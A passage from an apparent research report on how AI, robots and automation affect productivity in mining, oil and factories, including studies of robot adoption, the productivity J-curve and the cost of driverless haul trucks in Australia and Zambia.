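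Wells earned about $8 million each on average, but the best choices would have earned $16 million. The difference across all wells was about $35 billion. Companies could not have earned all of that, because Covert's estimate uses results they did not have when they drilled. So he repeated the calculation for each well using only the data available at the time. By this measure, companies earned 80 percent of the achievable profit in 2005 but only 60 percent in 2012, because the data improved faster than their decisions did.

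North Dakota publishes each well's inputs and output after six months. By 2012, the company fracking a typical well could learn from 171 of its own wells and 2,786 drilled by others. Most companies still gave more weight to their own results. They also avoided designs with uncertain profits, even though trying them would have produced useful information.

This is encouraging for AI because software can analyse thousands of competitors' wells without favouring the company's own. But software can't learn much about amounts of sand and water that nobody has tried, and managers who dislike experiments may reject its advice. In countries where one state company holds all the drilling data, software may also have fewer outside results to learn from. The study covers the years before the current wave of AI, so it measures the room for improvement, not AI's success.

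### Why lower costs may not raise output

In oil, as in copper mining, revenue per worker moves with prices, which can hide the effect of AI. Aramco produced 4 percent more oil and gas in 2025 than in 2024, but its average crude price fell by 14 percent and its revenue by 7 percent. Production is also a poor measure of efficiency, because the Saudi government caps crude output.

If a quota limits oil production, AI can cut costs but may not raise output. Suppose a country may produce 1 million barrels a day, and AI raises its capacity from 1 million to 1.05 million. Output stays the same unless the government raises the limit. The company can still close its most expensive wells or drill fewer new ones, and the spare capacity is useful in an emergency. Preventing a breakdown is worth less than it would be without a quota, because another field can make up the lost production.

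Lower costs still raise value added, but the effect depends on how expensive the oil is to extract. At a price of $69 a barrel, a producer that buys $5 of supplies per barrel has a value added of $64. Cutting its use of supplies by 10 percent raises value added by only 0.8 percent. The same percentage cut would raise value added by 5.7 percent for a producer that needs $25 of supplies per barrel. Savings from AI therefore raise value added proportionally less in the countries where oil is cheapest to extract.

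As oil and gas fields age, their falling output works against any gain, much as falling ore grades do in mining:

output after t years = initial output × (1 – annual decline rate)^t

If a field's output falls by 5 percent a year, it produces 40 percent less after ten years. AI that raised its output by 2 percent would offset less than five months of that decline. Equinor hopes to keep its Norwegian production at the 2020 level until 2035. If its existing fields declined at the same rate, it would have to replace about 480,000 barrels a day every ten years to do so. Flat production could therefore be a success for its engineers but add nothing to growth in output per worker.

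Companies' survey answers fit this pattern of lower costs without much extra output. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Energy, Resources, and Industrials Industry* (2026) covers 591 business and technology leaders involved in their companies' AI projects. Only 17 percent said AI was already increasing revenue, although 76 percent hoped it would. Deloitte sells AI advice, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

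### Cheaper and more reliable electricity

Some oil exporters can export more without exceeding their production quotas by burning less oil in their own power stations. If a country burns 500,000 barrels a day to make electricity, using 2.5 percent less frees 12,500 barrels a day for export, worth about $320 million a year at $70 a barrel. Gas exporters can gain in the same way if they have spare pipeline or liquefaction capacity.

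Electricity is also a major cost for mines and smelters. An aluminium smelter typically uses around 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal, which costs $700 at $50 per megawatt-hour. If it sells each tonne for $2,500 and spends $1,900 on electricity and other supplies, its value added is $600. Using 5 percent less electricity would save $35 a tonne and raise value added by nearly 6 percent. The IEA estimates that AI could reduce energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries such as steel and aluminium.

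A 5 percent cut in the price of electricity would save the smelter just as much money, but it would not raise the smelter's labour productivity, because statisticians remove price changes when they measure productivity. If the price fell because power stations burned less fuel, the productivity gain would appear in the electricity industry. Higher fuel prices can also outweigh such savings. In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

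More reliable electricity raises output directly. The copper plant in the earlier example produces 510 tonnes a day, or about $212,000 worth of copper an hour, so 20 hours of power cuts a year would delay more than $4 million in sales. A single long outage can be far worse for a smelter, because the molten metal may solidify and damage the equipment. AI can help prevent outages by identifying failing transformers or trees growing too close to a line, but it can't make up for a serious shortage of power stations.

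## What do robots and AI do to productivity in factories?

The evidence is better for factories than for mines or oil fields, because economists have studied official data on thousands of plants instead of relying on company announcements. Robots have been studied the longest, and they seem to have raised productivity less than early studies suggested. For AI, the most detailed data come from the United States, where plants that used more of it in 2021 were slightly less productive than similar plants that used less.

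An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, without an operator. Most robots of the 1990s and 2000s repeated programmed movements, so they would not meet the US Census Bureau's definition of AI. But they show how a machine that does one task well can affect a whole company, industry or region.

### Robots in 17 countries

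The best-known estimate comes from *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raising its level by roughly 5 percent over the period. Robots also raised multifactor productivity and lowered the prices of the goods produced.

Fast-growing industries may have had more money to spend on robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore also used the share of each American industry's working hours in 1980 that went to jobs robots could replace. Later growth could not have influenced this share, and industries where it was higher went on to install more robots.

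The weakness of the study is that many of its industries had hardly any robots. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reanalysed the data in *Robots at Work?* and found that manufacturing industries had added an average of 1.967 robots per million hours worked, while other industries, including mining, construction and utilities, had added only 0.084. The original study also ranked industries by how many robots they added, which made tiny differences look large. The ranking treated a gap of 0.087 robots per million hours, between an industry near the bottom and one in the middle, as equal to a gap of 7.8, between the one in the middle and one near the top.

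When Bekhtiar and colleagues looked only at manufacturing, the coefficient linking robots to value added per hour fell from 0.663 to 0.024, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original result thus came largely from comparing factories with industries such as education and farming, which differ in many other ways. The effect was positive again when they adjusted for workers' age and the share of women in the workforce. In a later version that covered manufacturing and mining, they found an effect on labour productivity about half as large as the original. They found no significant effect for 2008–2015 in any group of industries.

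Robots probably raised productivity in the factories that used them, but the study's estimate of 0.36 percentage points a year looks too high. The study provides almost no evidence about mining, because mines had so few robots.

### What happened to the workers

A factory can raise its output per worker by replacing people with robots, but the country gains less if those people don't find other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured this effect in American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. In simplified form, they calculated each area's exposure to robots as:

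exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If car plants employ 20 percent of an area's workers and the car industry adds 10 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. A mining town would have an exposure close to zero. The study used the spread of robots in European industries to separate technical progress from problems specific to American companies.

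In the affected area, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent. The estimated national effects were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42 percent, because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods and higher profits. The national estimate is equivalent to about 3.3 fewer jobs per robot.

The method fails if something else harmed the same industries in both the United States and Europe while they were installing robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for several such causes, including imports from China, and found that the areas most exposed to robots had not been declining before 1990. The local results are therefore fairly convincing. The national figures are less certain because they depend on a model of how areas trade with each other.

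A simple calculation shows why this matters for national income:

output per person = output per worker × share of people with jobs

If robots raised a country's output per worker by 0.5 percent while the share of people with jobs fell from 60.0 to 59.8 percent, output per person would rise by less than 0.2 percent. The same calculation applies to a mine that replaces its drivers with automated trucks.

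### Spanish companies that bought robots

Data on whole industries can't show which companies bought robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) uses a survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 that asked each company whether it used them. Companies that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt robots, so simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would overstate the effect of robots. The paper instead compares how the two groups changed over time, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand.

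Within four years, robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent and employment by about 10 percent, so output per worker rose by roughly 9 to 14 percent. Multifactor productivity rose slightly, and only among exporters, perhaps because they could spread the cost of robots over more sales. Much of the increase in output per worker therefore seems to have come from using more equipment and materials, not from using them more efficiently.

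The whole industry gained less than the adopters did, because adopters took some of their new sales from competitors. Suppose two companies each sell 100 units. One buys robots and its sales rise to 120, while the other's fall to 90. The adopter now sells 33 percent more than its competitor, but the two together sell only 5 percent more than before. In Spain, companies without robots lost about 10 percent of their jobs when robot users accounted for half of their industry's sales. An industry's average productivity can still rise when work moves to its more efficient companies.

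### Combining 81 studies

*Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2024) collected 1,813 estimates from 81 studies. Most studies found that robots raised productivity, but the collection showed strong signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favour positive results. Small, imprecise studies should overestimate the true effect about as often as they underestimate it, so if most of the published ones overestimate it, some low estimates have probably gone unpublished.

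After correcting for this bias, Schneider concluded that robots provided "at best a marginal boost". He works for VDMA, an association of German machinery makers, which would gain more from the opposite conclusion. The effect was weakest in companies with few robots, which suggests start-up costs, and in those that already had many, which suggests that they had automated the most suitable tasks first.

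The review reports mixed results for poorer and resource-exporting countries. It cites studies that found gains in Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, although large Russian companies showed none. One international comparison found gains only in industrialised countries, while another found that robots contributed more to growth in emerging economies. A study of 260 European regions found no effect on labour productivity, because workers moved from manufacturing to less productive industries.

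### How many factories use AI

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 23 percent of US plants used AI in 2021, based on a mandatory Census Bureau survey answered by about 28,500 plants. This figure overstates how much factories relied on AI, because a plant counted as a user even if AI handled only a small part of one activity. Average intensity of use was about 8 percent.

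Managers most often named cost as an obstacle (43 percent), followed by the lack of a suitable use (28 percent). Plants that were more productive beforehand were no more likely to use AI. McElheran and colleagues found weak signs that heavier users had been less productive in 2019, which makes it harder to tell how much of their later disadvantage came from AI.

### Lower productivity at first

To measure AI's effect on productivity, McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers about AI into a single index. They report results for an increase in the index of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much plants differ. The results therefore describe using more AI, not just switching from none to some.

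Plants with more AI had higher value added, but many of them were also larger, and the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for size and industry. After also adjusting for management, workers' education, other digital technology and the amount of equipment, plants with one standard deviation more AI had 1.33 percent lower multifactor productivity.

Plants may differ in ways that the survey did not record. The economists therefore used a second set of data, on about 55,000 companies, to compare each company in 2017 with itself in 2012. This removes the effect of any company trait that stayed the same, such as a good location. They assumed that almost no company used AI in 2012, which is plausible but not certain. They also tracked the growth of the surviving companies until 2021.

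| Comparison | What it measures | Effect of one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, 2021 | Multifactor productivity | –1.3% |
| Same company, 2012 and 2017 | Multifactor productivity | –1.9% |
| Marginal adopters, 2021 | Multifactor productivity | –44% |
| Surviving companies, 2017–2021 | Growth in labour productivity over four years | +0.3% |

The first two results are similar despite coming from different data and methods, which makes a small initial loss fairly credible. The 44 percent loss is far larger and needs a separate explanation.

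### Why the 44 percent loss is not an average

The 44 percent figure comes from a method called instrumental variables. It looks for something that makes some plants use more AI but has no other effect on their productivity. Here, that "instrument" was whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Managers who did not name it ran plants that used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations. Their plants also had about 6 percent lower labour productivity, which is –0.064 in natural logarithms. The method attributes the whole difference in productivity to the small difference in AI use:

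effect of AI = difference in productivity ÷ difference in AI use = –0.064 ÷ 0.083 = –0.77

Converted from logarithms, this is a 54 percent loss of labour productivity for each standard deviation increase in AI use. The same calculation for multifactor productivity gives –0.587, or a loss of 44 percent. The method multiplies a productivity difference of about 5 percent between two groups of plants by 12, because the groups' AI use differs by only a twelfth of a standard deviation.

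The result describes only plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. Companies that expected large benefits do not affect the estimate because they would have hired experts or paid consultants anyway. Companies with no use for AI do not affect it either, because they would not have adopted AI even with the expertise. The plants that the result does describe were poorly prepared. They were 60 percent less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised, and about half as likely to share a site with their company's headquarters.

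The estimate is also imprecise. By the usual statistical standard, the true loss for these plants could be between about 13 and 65 percent. An earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

The method would also mislead if the managers' answers were linked to productivity for reasons other than AI. For example, good managers who had studied AI closely might be more likely to notice that their plant lacked expertise. Plants reporting a shortage would then be more productive because of their managers, and the method would wrongly attribute the lower productivity of the other plants to AI. McElheran and colleagues tested for such problems in two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use: plants that make small custom orders, and companies with a single plant. In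 these groups, productivity did not differ significantly between plants that reported a shortage and plants that did not. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out for other plants.

The 44 percent figure is therefore best read as a warning that AI can do serious damage in a badly prepared factory. The estimates of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide for a typical plant.

### The productivity J-curve

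A productivity J-curve is a fall in productivity after adopting a new technology, followed by a larger rise. It is named for its graph, which looks like the letter J. One of the two main explanations for the fall is that the technology disrupts production. Machines stop while engineers install sensors, the software tests settings that work poorly, and workers make mistakes with unfamiliar procedures.

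The other explanation is that the plant is making an investment that statisticians don't count. When workers spend months cleaning data and training a model, their wages count as a cost, but the model often doesn't count as output, so productivity appears to fall. Later, when the model raises output, statisticians count the extra output but not the model as an input, so productivity appears to grow faster than it does.

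Suppose a plant with 100 workers has value added of $20 million a year. In one case, five workers spend a year building an AI system worth $1 million instead of making products. In the other, the plant buys a ready-made system, and the resulting stoppages cost it $1 million. From the second year, either system adds $0.4 million a year.

| Year | Measured value added in both cases | True output if workers build the system | True output if the system causes stoppages |
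|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20.0 million | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Year 1 | $19.0 million | $20.0 million | $19.0 million |
| Year 2 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | $20.4 million |

In both cases, value added falls by 5 percent and then rises by 7.4 percent, leaving a lasting gain of only 2 percent over the starting level. The two cases look the same in the statistics, but the difference matters to a government because only the plant with stoppages has wasted output.

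McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to real disruption. At the marginal adopters, AI increased the stock of half-finished goods, which usually pile up when one stage of production outpaces the next. These plants also bought more robots and cut jobs. Uncounted investment alone would not explain the half-finished goods, so disruption was probably part of the cause. But uncounted investment could also have contributed, and the study doesn't measure how much time workers spent building AI systems.

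Evidence for the later rise is weaker. Among companies that survived until 2021, those with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had 0.3 percent higher growth in labour productivity over four years. If this is comparable with the earlier loss of 1.9 percent, they had recovered less than a fifth of it, and had not necessarily overtaken companies without AI. The economists warn that these results, which leave out companies that closed, probably overstate the long-term benefit.

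Younger businesses did better. McElheran and colleagues put their gain at roughly 2 percent over the four years, but the equation behind this figure implies that only the very youngest gained so much:

gain in labour productivity growth, in percent = 1.97 – 0.514 × ln(company's age in years)

The gain is 2 percent for a one-year-old company, 0.8 percent at 10 years and 0.3 percent at 25 years. It disappears at about 46 years.

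The data show the initial fall in productivity more clearly than the later rise. While productivity is still low, a company can't easily tell whether it is in the early stage of a J-curve or has bought a system that will never pay off.

### What older plants stopped doing

Among the marginal adopters, most of the loss occurred in plants at least 25 years old. This seems to be partly because these plants gave up management routines that had worked well. Such routines, which economists call structured management practices, include setting production targets that all workers know about, reviewing performance figures regularly and finding the cause of each fault. In one American car plant, for example, workers used whiteboards to tell engineers about problems that needed fixing.

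At older plants, a one standard deviation increase in AI use reduced the use of these practices by 0.83 standard deviations. The largest declines were in workers' awareness of production targets and in reviews of performance figures by non-managers. Factories may have assumed that software could replace these routines, even though it lacked some of the information workers had.

To estimate how much this decline lowered productivity, McElheran and colleagues used results from an earlier experiment in Indian factories, which measured how much such practices raise it. They calculated that dropping the practices would lower productivity by about 32 percent, and concluded that this explains roughly half of the 68 percent total loss at older plants.

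That share depends on the method of calculation. A plant that loses 32 percent of its productivity because of dropped routines keeps 68 percent. For the total loss to reach 68 percent, other causes must remove 53 percent of what remains, so they do more damage than the dropped routines. In logarithms, where successive losses add up, the dropped routines explain about 35 percent of the total, close to the one-third that McElheran and colleagues reported in an earlier version. By either method, managers could have prevented a large part of the loss.

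### Evidence from Canada and Australia

Canadian companies that use AI are more productive than others, but AI may not be the reason. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarises a study that combined surveys from 2019 and 2021 with business records. AI users had 16.8 percent higher labour productivity than companies of similar size, age and industry. The gap fell to 10.2 percent after adjusting for how productive they had been before adopting AI. It fell to 5.1 percent and was no longer statistically significant after also adjusting for research spending, cloud computing, data analysis, robots and training. AI use had no significant relationship with short-term productivity growth.

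The study is not precise enough to rule out a real gap of 5.1 percent, which would be valuable. The last adjustment may also remove some of AI's benefit if companies bought computing services or trained workers to use AI. The results cover the whole economy, so they don't show whether AI had a different effect in mines, oil fields or factories.

In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2 percent of Canadian businesses had used AI to produce goods or services during the previous year, up from 6.1 percent two years earlier, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). But the most common uses were analysing data and text. Only 4.6 percent of those businesses, or about 0.9 percent of all businesses, used computer vision, which factories need to inspect products automatically. AI use was also lower in rural areas (9.9 percent) than in urban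 ones (21.0 percent), a disadvantage for industries that must operate near a deposit.

Hambur and Nguyen's *Profitable Adoption of Emerging Digital General-purpose Technologies* studies listed Australian companies that began to mention AI or cloud computing in annual reports and calls with investors. It finds that the skills and experience of a company's board seem important for making adoption profitable. Companies with relevant experience on the board also appeared more likely to hire people and make other changes that help them use the technology. The result holds when mining companies are left out, so a mining boom does not explain it. But the study measures profits instead of productivity and does not separate AI from cloud computing. A company may also mention a technology that it barely uses.

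In the Canadian, Australian and American studies, companies that do well with AI usually have other advantages too.

### From factories to mines and processing plants

Mineral processing plants, smelters and refineries most closely resemble what the American survey calls continuous-flow plants, which make large amounts of a few products. AI seems to disrupt these plants less. The instrumental-variable estimate of their loss in labour productivity was 33 percent, compared with 54 percent for marginal adopters in general. But the 33 percent estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 59 percent to a gain of 12 percent. A smaller loss still makes sense, because a plant that repeats the same process every day gives software more useful data to learn from.

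Ore processing plants are less predictable than many continuous-flow factories because the ore changes. An AI system may therefore need another period of adjustment when mining moves to a different part of the deposit.

Many mines and smelters are also old, and the American results suggest they should keep their existing routines when they introduce AI. The daily meetings and the metallurgists' right to reject recommendations may have helped the Bagdad project in this way, although one mine is not enough to prove it.

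Companies with several sites may be able to use what they learn at the first one at the others. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI at some of a company's plants raised labour productivity by about 40 percent at its other plants. That is implausibly large as a typical effect, and it comes from the same kind of method as the 44 percent loss. But some benefit is likely, since Freeport could reuse much of Bagdad's code elsewhere.

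Growth depends less on winning customers in mining than in manufacturing. American manufacturers that were trying to enter new markets suffered smaller losses from AI, and Spanish companies with robots took sales from their competitors. A copper mine can usually sell all its metal at the world price, but its deposit and equipment limit how much it can produce. A mine also loses less from a temporary stoppage than a factory whose customers go elsewhere, because it can still process the ore later.

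The robot studies provide little evidence about driverless trucks, because car makers had 38 percent of the robots in the American and European data and the trucks do not count as industrial robots. Their findings on local jobs do apply, however, and the effect could be worse in a remote mining town with few other employers.

Forecasts based on the tasks people do may also miss much of what AI can do in a mine. Three OECD economists project that over a decade AI will raise multifactor productivity by as little as 0.1 percentage points in industries with mostly manual work, including mining, and by up to 3 points in knowledge-based services (programme of the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity*, 2026). Because their method starts from how much AI helps with individual tasks, it probably captures the gain from an engineer writing reports faster better than the gain from software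 that recovers more copper from the same ore.

The J-curve also affects how a mine should test AI. Switching a system on and off on alternate days measures what the software does once it is installed, but not how much installing it disrupted the plant's other work. Suppose a concentrator recovered 85 percent of its copper before the project. Staff then spend less time on their old routines, and recovery drops to 84 percent on days when the AI is off. On days when it is on, recovery is 85 percent. The trial correctly shows a gain of one percentage point, but the plant is recovering no more copper than it did before it bought the system. To measure the effect of the whole project, the mine also has to compare its results with those from before the project, using the same types of ore.

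## Which conditions decide whether industrial AI pays off?

A driverless truck can save more than $400,000 a year in drivers' pay at an Australian mine, but probably less than $50,000 at a Zambian one. Software that recovers more copper earns about the same in both countries, because copper sells at the same world price. Wages therefore affect which kind of AI is worth buying. Results also depend on data, radio networks, skilled staff, capital and electricity, though the evidence for some of these conditions is thin.

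### Wages and driverless trucks

A truck that runs day and night needs four or five drivers. The median Australian miner earns A$2,832 a week, or about US$103,000 a year at 70 US cents to the Australian dollar. Average earnings were A$3,224 a week in May 2026, according to national statistics bureau figures quoted by MBA NSW, a builders' association. Neither figure is specific to truck drivers.

A 2026 pay deal at a Zambian cement company gives a rough guide to miners' pay in the country, because the mineworkers' union negotiated it. Efficacy News' *Chilanga Cement Workers Secure K900 Pay Rise Following 2026 Wage Talks* reports monthly pay of about 11,350 to 20,200 kwacha. That is about $6,800 to $12,100 a year at 20 kwacha to the dollar, the rate implied by Playroll's *Minimum Wage in Zambia*.

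Fitting an existing truck with an autonomous system costs $1 million to $3 million, according to Minermundo's *Autonomous Haulage Update* (2026), an industry blog. To compare this with a year's wages, the price has to be spread over the life of the system:

yearly cost = price × r ÷ [1 – (1 + r)^–n]

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the system lasts. The table assumes 8 percent and ten years.

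| Per truck, per year | Australia | Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of one driver | $103,000 | $6,800–$12,100 |
| Pay of four drivers | $412,000 | $27,000–$48,000 |
| Pay of five drivers | $515,000 | $34,000–$61,000 |
| Cost of a $1 million system | $149,000 | $149,000 |
| Cost of a $3 million system | $447,000 | $447,000 |

With four drivers per truck, the cheapest system breaks even on wages alone when a driver earns about $37,000 a year. The best-paid workers in the Zambian deal earn a third of that. Drivers at large copper mines may earn more, but even the average pay at First Quantum, which runs two of Zambia's biggest mines, is slightly below the break-even wage. The company paid $564 million to 15,661 employees across all its countries, an average of $36,000 including managers, according to its *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026).

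Zambian pay is rising. Konkola Copper Mines agreed to a 13 percent increase for 2026, according to Zambia Monitor. If pay rose that fast every year in dollars, the top cement wage would reach the break-even point in about nine years.

The calculation leaves out the controllers and technicians that a driverless fleet needs. In the earlier example of a mine with 50 trucks, 60 new staff replaced 200 drivers, a net reduction of 2.8 jobs per truck. Even at Australian pay, the wage saving is about $289,000 a year per truck, slightly less than the yearly cost of a $2 million system. Remote mines would also save on drivers' flights and housing.

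Savings other than labour therefore matter. *Autonomous Haul System Savings* (2016), an Australian conference paper, found that large iron ore miners reported improvements far greater than what they could save by employing fewer people. In an illustrative breakdown by Pitts, a writer for the trade magazine Skillings, a driverless fleet in a high-wage country saves $0.50 per tonne moved. Half of that comes from labour, and the rest from fuel, maintenance and higher productivity. If a Zambian mine saved only the other $0.25, a truck would have to move about 600,000 tonnes a year to pay for a $1 million system, or 1.8 million tonnes for a $3 million one. Large trucks at a busy mine can do this, but a mine whose trucks already wait at the shovel would gain less.

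High wages are not essential for industrial AI to pay off. China's miners earn much less than Australia's, yet China has two-thirds of the world's driverless mining trucks. Suppliers there target mines with difficult terrain, few available workers and strict safety requirements, according to a draft prospectus from the Chinese company EACON, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange. In another draft prospectus published by the exchange, a supplier says moving rock with its electric driverless trucks costs 33.5 percent less than with conventional diesel trucks, and 18.7 percent less than with driverless trucks that have an engine to recharge the battery. These figures imply that almost half of the saving over diesel comes from going fully electric rather than from automation.

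Cheaper equipment could also change the result for Zambia. An autonomous system for a road truck costs $125,000 to $150,000, and Goldman Sachs expects this to fall to $35,000 to $40,000 by 2035, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). At today's road-truck price, the yearly cost would be about $20,000, less than the pay of four Zambian cement workers. Mines also need their own radio network and control room, so they are unlikely to pay that little soon.

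Safety can justify the expense of driverless trucks even where wages are low. In June 2025, a driver died at Zambia's Sentinel pit after reportedly losing control of a dump truck on the way down, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Zambia*. A driverless truck could have had the same accident without killing anyone, although better roads and brakes might have prevented it at lower cost.

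### Plant control in a low-wage country

First Quantum's two Zambian mines produced about 370,000 tonnes of copper in 2025. If all of it came from flotation plants with 85 percent recovery, raising recovery by one percentage point would add about 4,400 tonnes a year, worth $43 million at the 2025 price. That is 11 percent of the company's $389 million Zambian wage bill (Mining Weekly, 2026). The company would have to automate about 900 trucks to save as much in drivers' pay, even if drivers earned the top cement-industry wage.

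Such a large possible gain could cover high costs. A $20 million project, spread over five years at 15 percent interest, would cost $6 million a year, so it would break even with a gain of only 0.14 percentage points. But it would be hard to tell whether the plant had achieved that. Detecting such a small gain would take about 900 pairs of days by the formula for on-and-off trials, even with well-matched ore. A company would have to rely on larger improvements or accept some uncertainty.

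The one-point gain is an assumption, not a result from Zambia. EY's *Precision over volume* (2026) reports that advanced process control has improved recovery at mineral processing plants, but it gives no figures, and EY sells advice to mining companies.

### Sensors and usable data

AI in a processing plant depends on many instruments working at once. If a model uses 20 sensors that fail independently, and each gives a good reading 98 percent of the time, all 20 do so at once only 67 percent of the time. If each sensor gives a good reading 99.5 percent of the time, this rises to 90 percent. Software can estimate some missing values, but a plant may gain more from repairing its instruments than from buying a better model.

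Many industrial companies struggle to move AI from trials to regular use. In the Deloitte survey, 26 percent of energy, resources and industrial companies had put at least 40 percent of their AI experiments into production, compared with 38 percent in technology, media and telecoms. Trials often use cleaned data from a few machines, and the same model can perform worse with different equipment or faulty sensors. This could explain the gap between industries, but software companies also have fewer safety checks to complete.

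Data from American factories provide somewhat better evidence, because the plants that lost the most from AI were much less digitalised than average. But those plants also differed in other ways, so their lack of data may not have caused the losses.

Access to other companies' data also matters. *From Hype to Output* (Wyonch, 2026), a study of Canada, cites research by Corrado and colleagues which found that proprietary data make the companies that own them more efficient but slow the spread of innovation. So far, the second effect has been larger. North Dakota avoids part of this problem by requiring oil companies to disclose their well results.

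### Communications at remote sites

Driverless trucks stop when they lose their network connection, so many mines have built private 5G networks, according to Pitts. Rio Tinto's trucks gained about 700 hours of work a year from automation, or 1.9 hours a day. Network failures that stopped the fleet for two hours a day would cancel that gain.

The trucks also rely on satellite positioning signals, which solar activity can disrupt and attackers can jam or imitate with cheap equipment, as CCE Online News reports. If a truck loses the signal, lidar and inertial sensors can help it stop safely or continue for a while.

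A processing plant depends less on these links because cables can connect its instruments to a computer on site. This is another reason to start with plant control at a remote mine with a poor connection. Rural businesses in Canada use AI less than urban ones, but this is only weak evidence for this condition, since rural and urban areas also have different industries.

### Scale and a steady process

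A mine needs one control room and one network whether it has six driverless trucks or 60. If these cost $3 million a year, that comes to $500,000 per truck for the smaller fleet and $50,000 for the larger one. Some systems therefore pay off only at large mines.

Adoption in China follows this pattern. At the end of 2025, EACON's system was in use at 19 of the country's 41 open-pit coal mines with an approved capacity above 10 million tonnes a year, according to Tiger Brokers' *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO*. It was in use at seven of the 12 largest open-pit mines. One supplier's customers are not a random sample, but smaller mines would have little reason to hold back if fixed costs were low.

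The minimum size at which automation pays off may be falling. The building-materials company Heidelberg Materials has agreed to put autonomous systems on more than 100 quarry trucks over three years, according to Mining Technology. At a gold mine in Western Australia, six converted trucks now work without drivers on the day shift, according to EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). Neither case shows that a small fleet is profitable, because suppliers may accept losses to enter a market.

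A steady process also seems to help. American continuous-flow plants had smaller losses, though that estimate is imprecise. A mine with many rock types in its ore body would need to retrain its model more often or use a separate model for each type.

### Engineers who can maintain the system

Models need upkeep as the ore changes and staff replace sensors, so a mine needs people who understand both the process and the software. Companies in the Deloitte survey named insufficient skills as the biggest barrier to using AI in their existing work. According to Wyonch, many Canadian businesses said in surveys that they didn't know enough to use AI or that it wasn't relevant to their work.

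Lower-income exporters may also lose the specialists they train. The Zambia Chamber of Mines' *Searching for Talent* (2017) describes a global shortage of mining skills and the emigration of skilled Zambians. Its interviews are almost a decade old, and the chamber represents mining companies, which would benefit from more public spending on training.

Multinational companies can move experts between countries. In 2023, First Quantum sent a shift supervisor with milling experience from its mine in Panama to Sentinel in Zambia. He joined a team improving the equipment that sorts ground ore by size, and the company credits his knowledge with directly increasing the plant's production. The company gives no figures, but the example suggests that some gains depend more on experienced people than on AI.

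Large losses at badly prepared American factories suggest that hiring AI experts isn't enough. EY writes that two mines with similar ore, trucks and operating methods can get very different results. It attributes this to differences in how people work, but doesn't name the mines or rule out other causes.

### Capital and electricity

Interest rates matter because a company pays for most of an autonomous system before it earns anything back. At 15 percent interest, a $1 million system with a ten-year life costs $199,000 a year, a third more than at 8 percent, so the break-even wage for a driver rises from $37,000 to $50,000. Low wages and high interest rates therefore both favor keeping drivers.

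Foreign ownership weakens this barrier. First Quantum, Barrick, Vedanta and China Nonferrous control four of Zambia's main copper mines, according to IISD's *Zambia Country Profile* (2026). They can raise money abroad, so Zambian bank rates matter less to them than to local companies. But investors still charge more when they doubt that a government will respect mining rights or keep taxes stable. Mining for Zambia, an industry website, credits $12 billion of investment commitments to reforms of debt, mining taxes and the security of mining rights. Higher copper prices probably helped too.

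A 2024 drought in Zambia also tested the need for reliable power. It cut electricity supplies and caused outages, but the economy still grew by 4 percent, according to the World Bank's *Zambia Economic Update* (2025). Copper production rose by 12 percent, partly because two large mines had resumed operations, according to PwC's *Zambia 2025 Mining Industry Report* (2025). First Quantum bought extra electricity from neighbouring countries to keep its mines running, according to its *2024 ESG Report* (2025).

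Large mines can therefore get around a national power shortage if they can afford imported electricity and the transmission lines have room to carry it. Small companies usually can't. The Zambian figures don't show how much more copper the mines would have produced with a normal power supply, or how much the imported electricity cost them.

### Safety rules and labour agreements

EACON's record in China and Australia suggests how much the pace of adoption can differ. By the end of 2025, the company had more than 500 driverless trucks at a single mine in China, according to Tiger Brokers. EACON (2026) announced in January that one converted truck had begun testing in Australia without a safety driver. By July, it had six trucks working at another Australian site, but only during the day. Stricter requirements in Australia, EACON's shorter experience there and the extra work of converting another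 manufacturer's trucks may each explain part of the difference.

Introducing equipment cautiously costs a mine money, because it pays for the equipment before it gets the full benefit. Caution can still be worthwhile, since an early accident could stop the whole fleet and make workers less willing to accept the next system.

Labour agreements affect how quickly automation reduces a company's wage bill. If a mine promises not to dismiss anyone and 10 percent of its drivers leave each year, it will still have 73 percent of them after three years. It can move some to other jobs or use them to expand production. It could instead pay each displaced driver a year's wages, which would use up the first year's saving. Either arrangement makes automation less profitable at first, but may prevent a strike that would cost more.

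### Adoption in five exporting countries

The best international data cover driverless trucks and other mobile equipment. This table shows GlobalData's figures, taken from three Mining Technology articles. The last column also includes remote-controlled trucks, underground loaders and surface drills.

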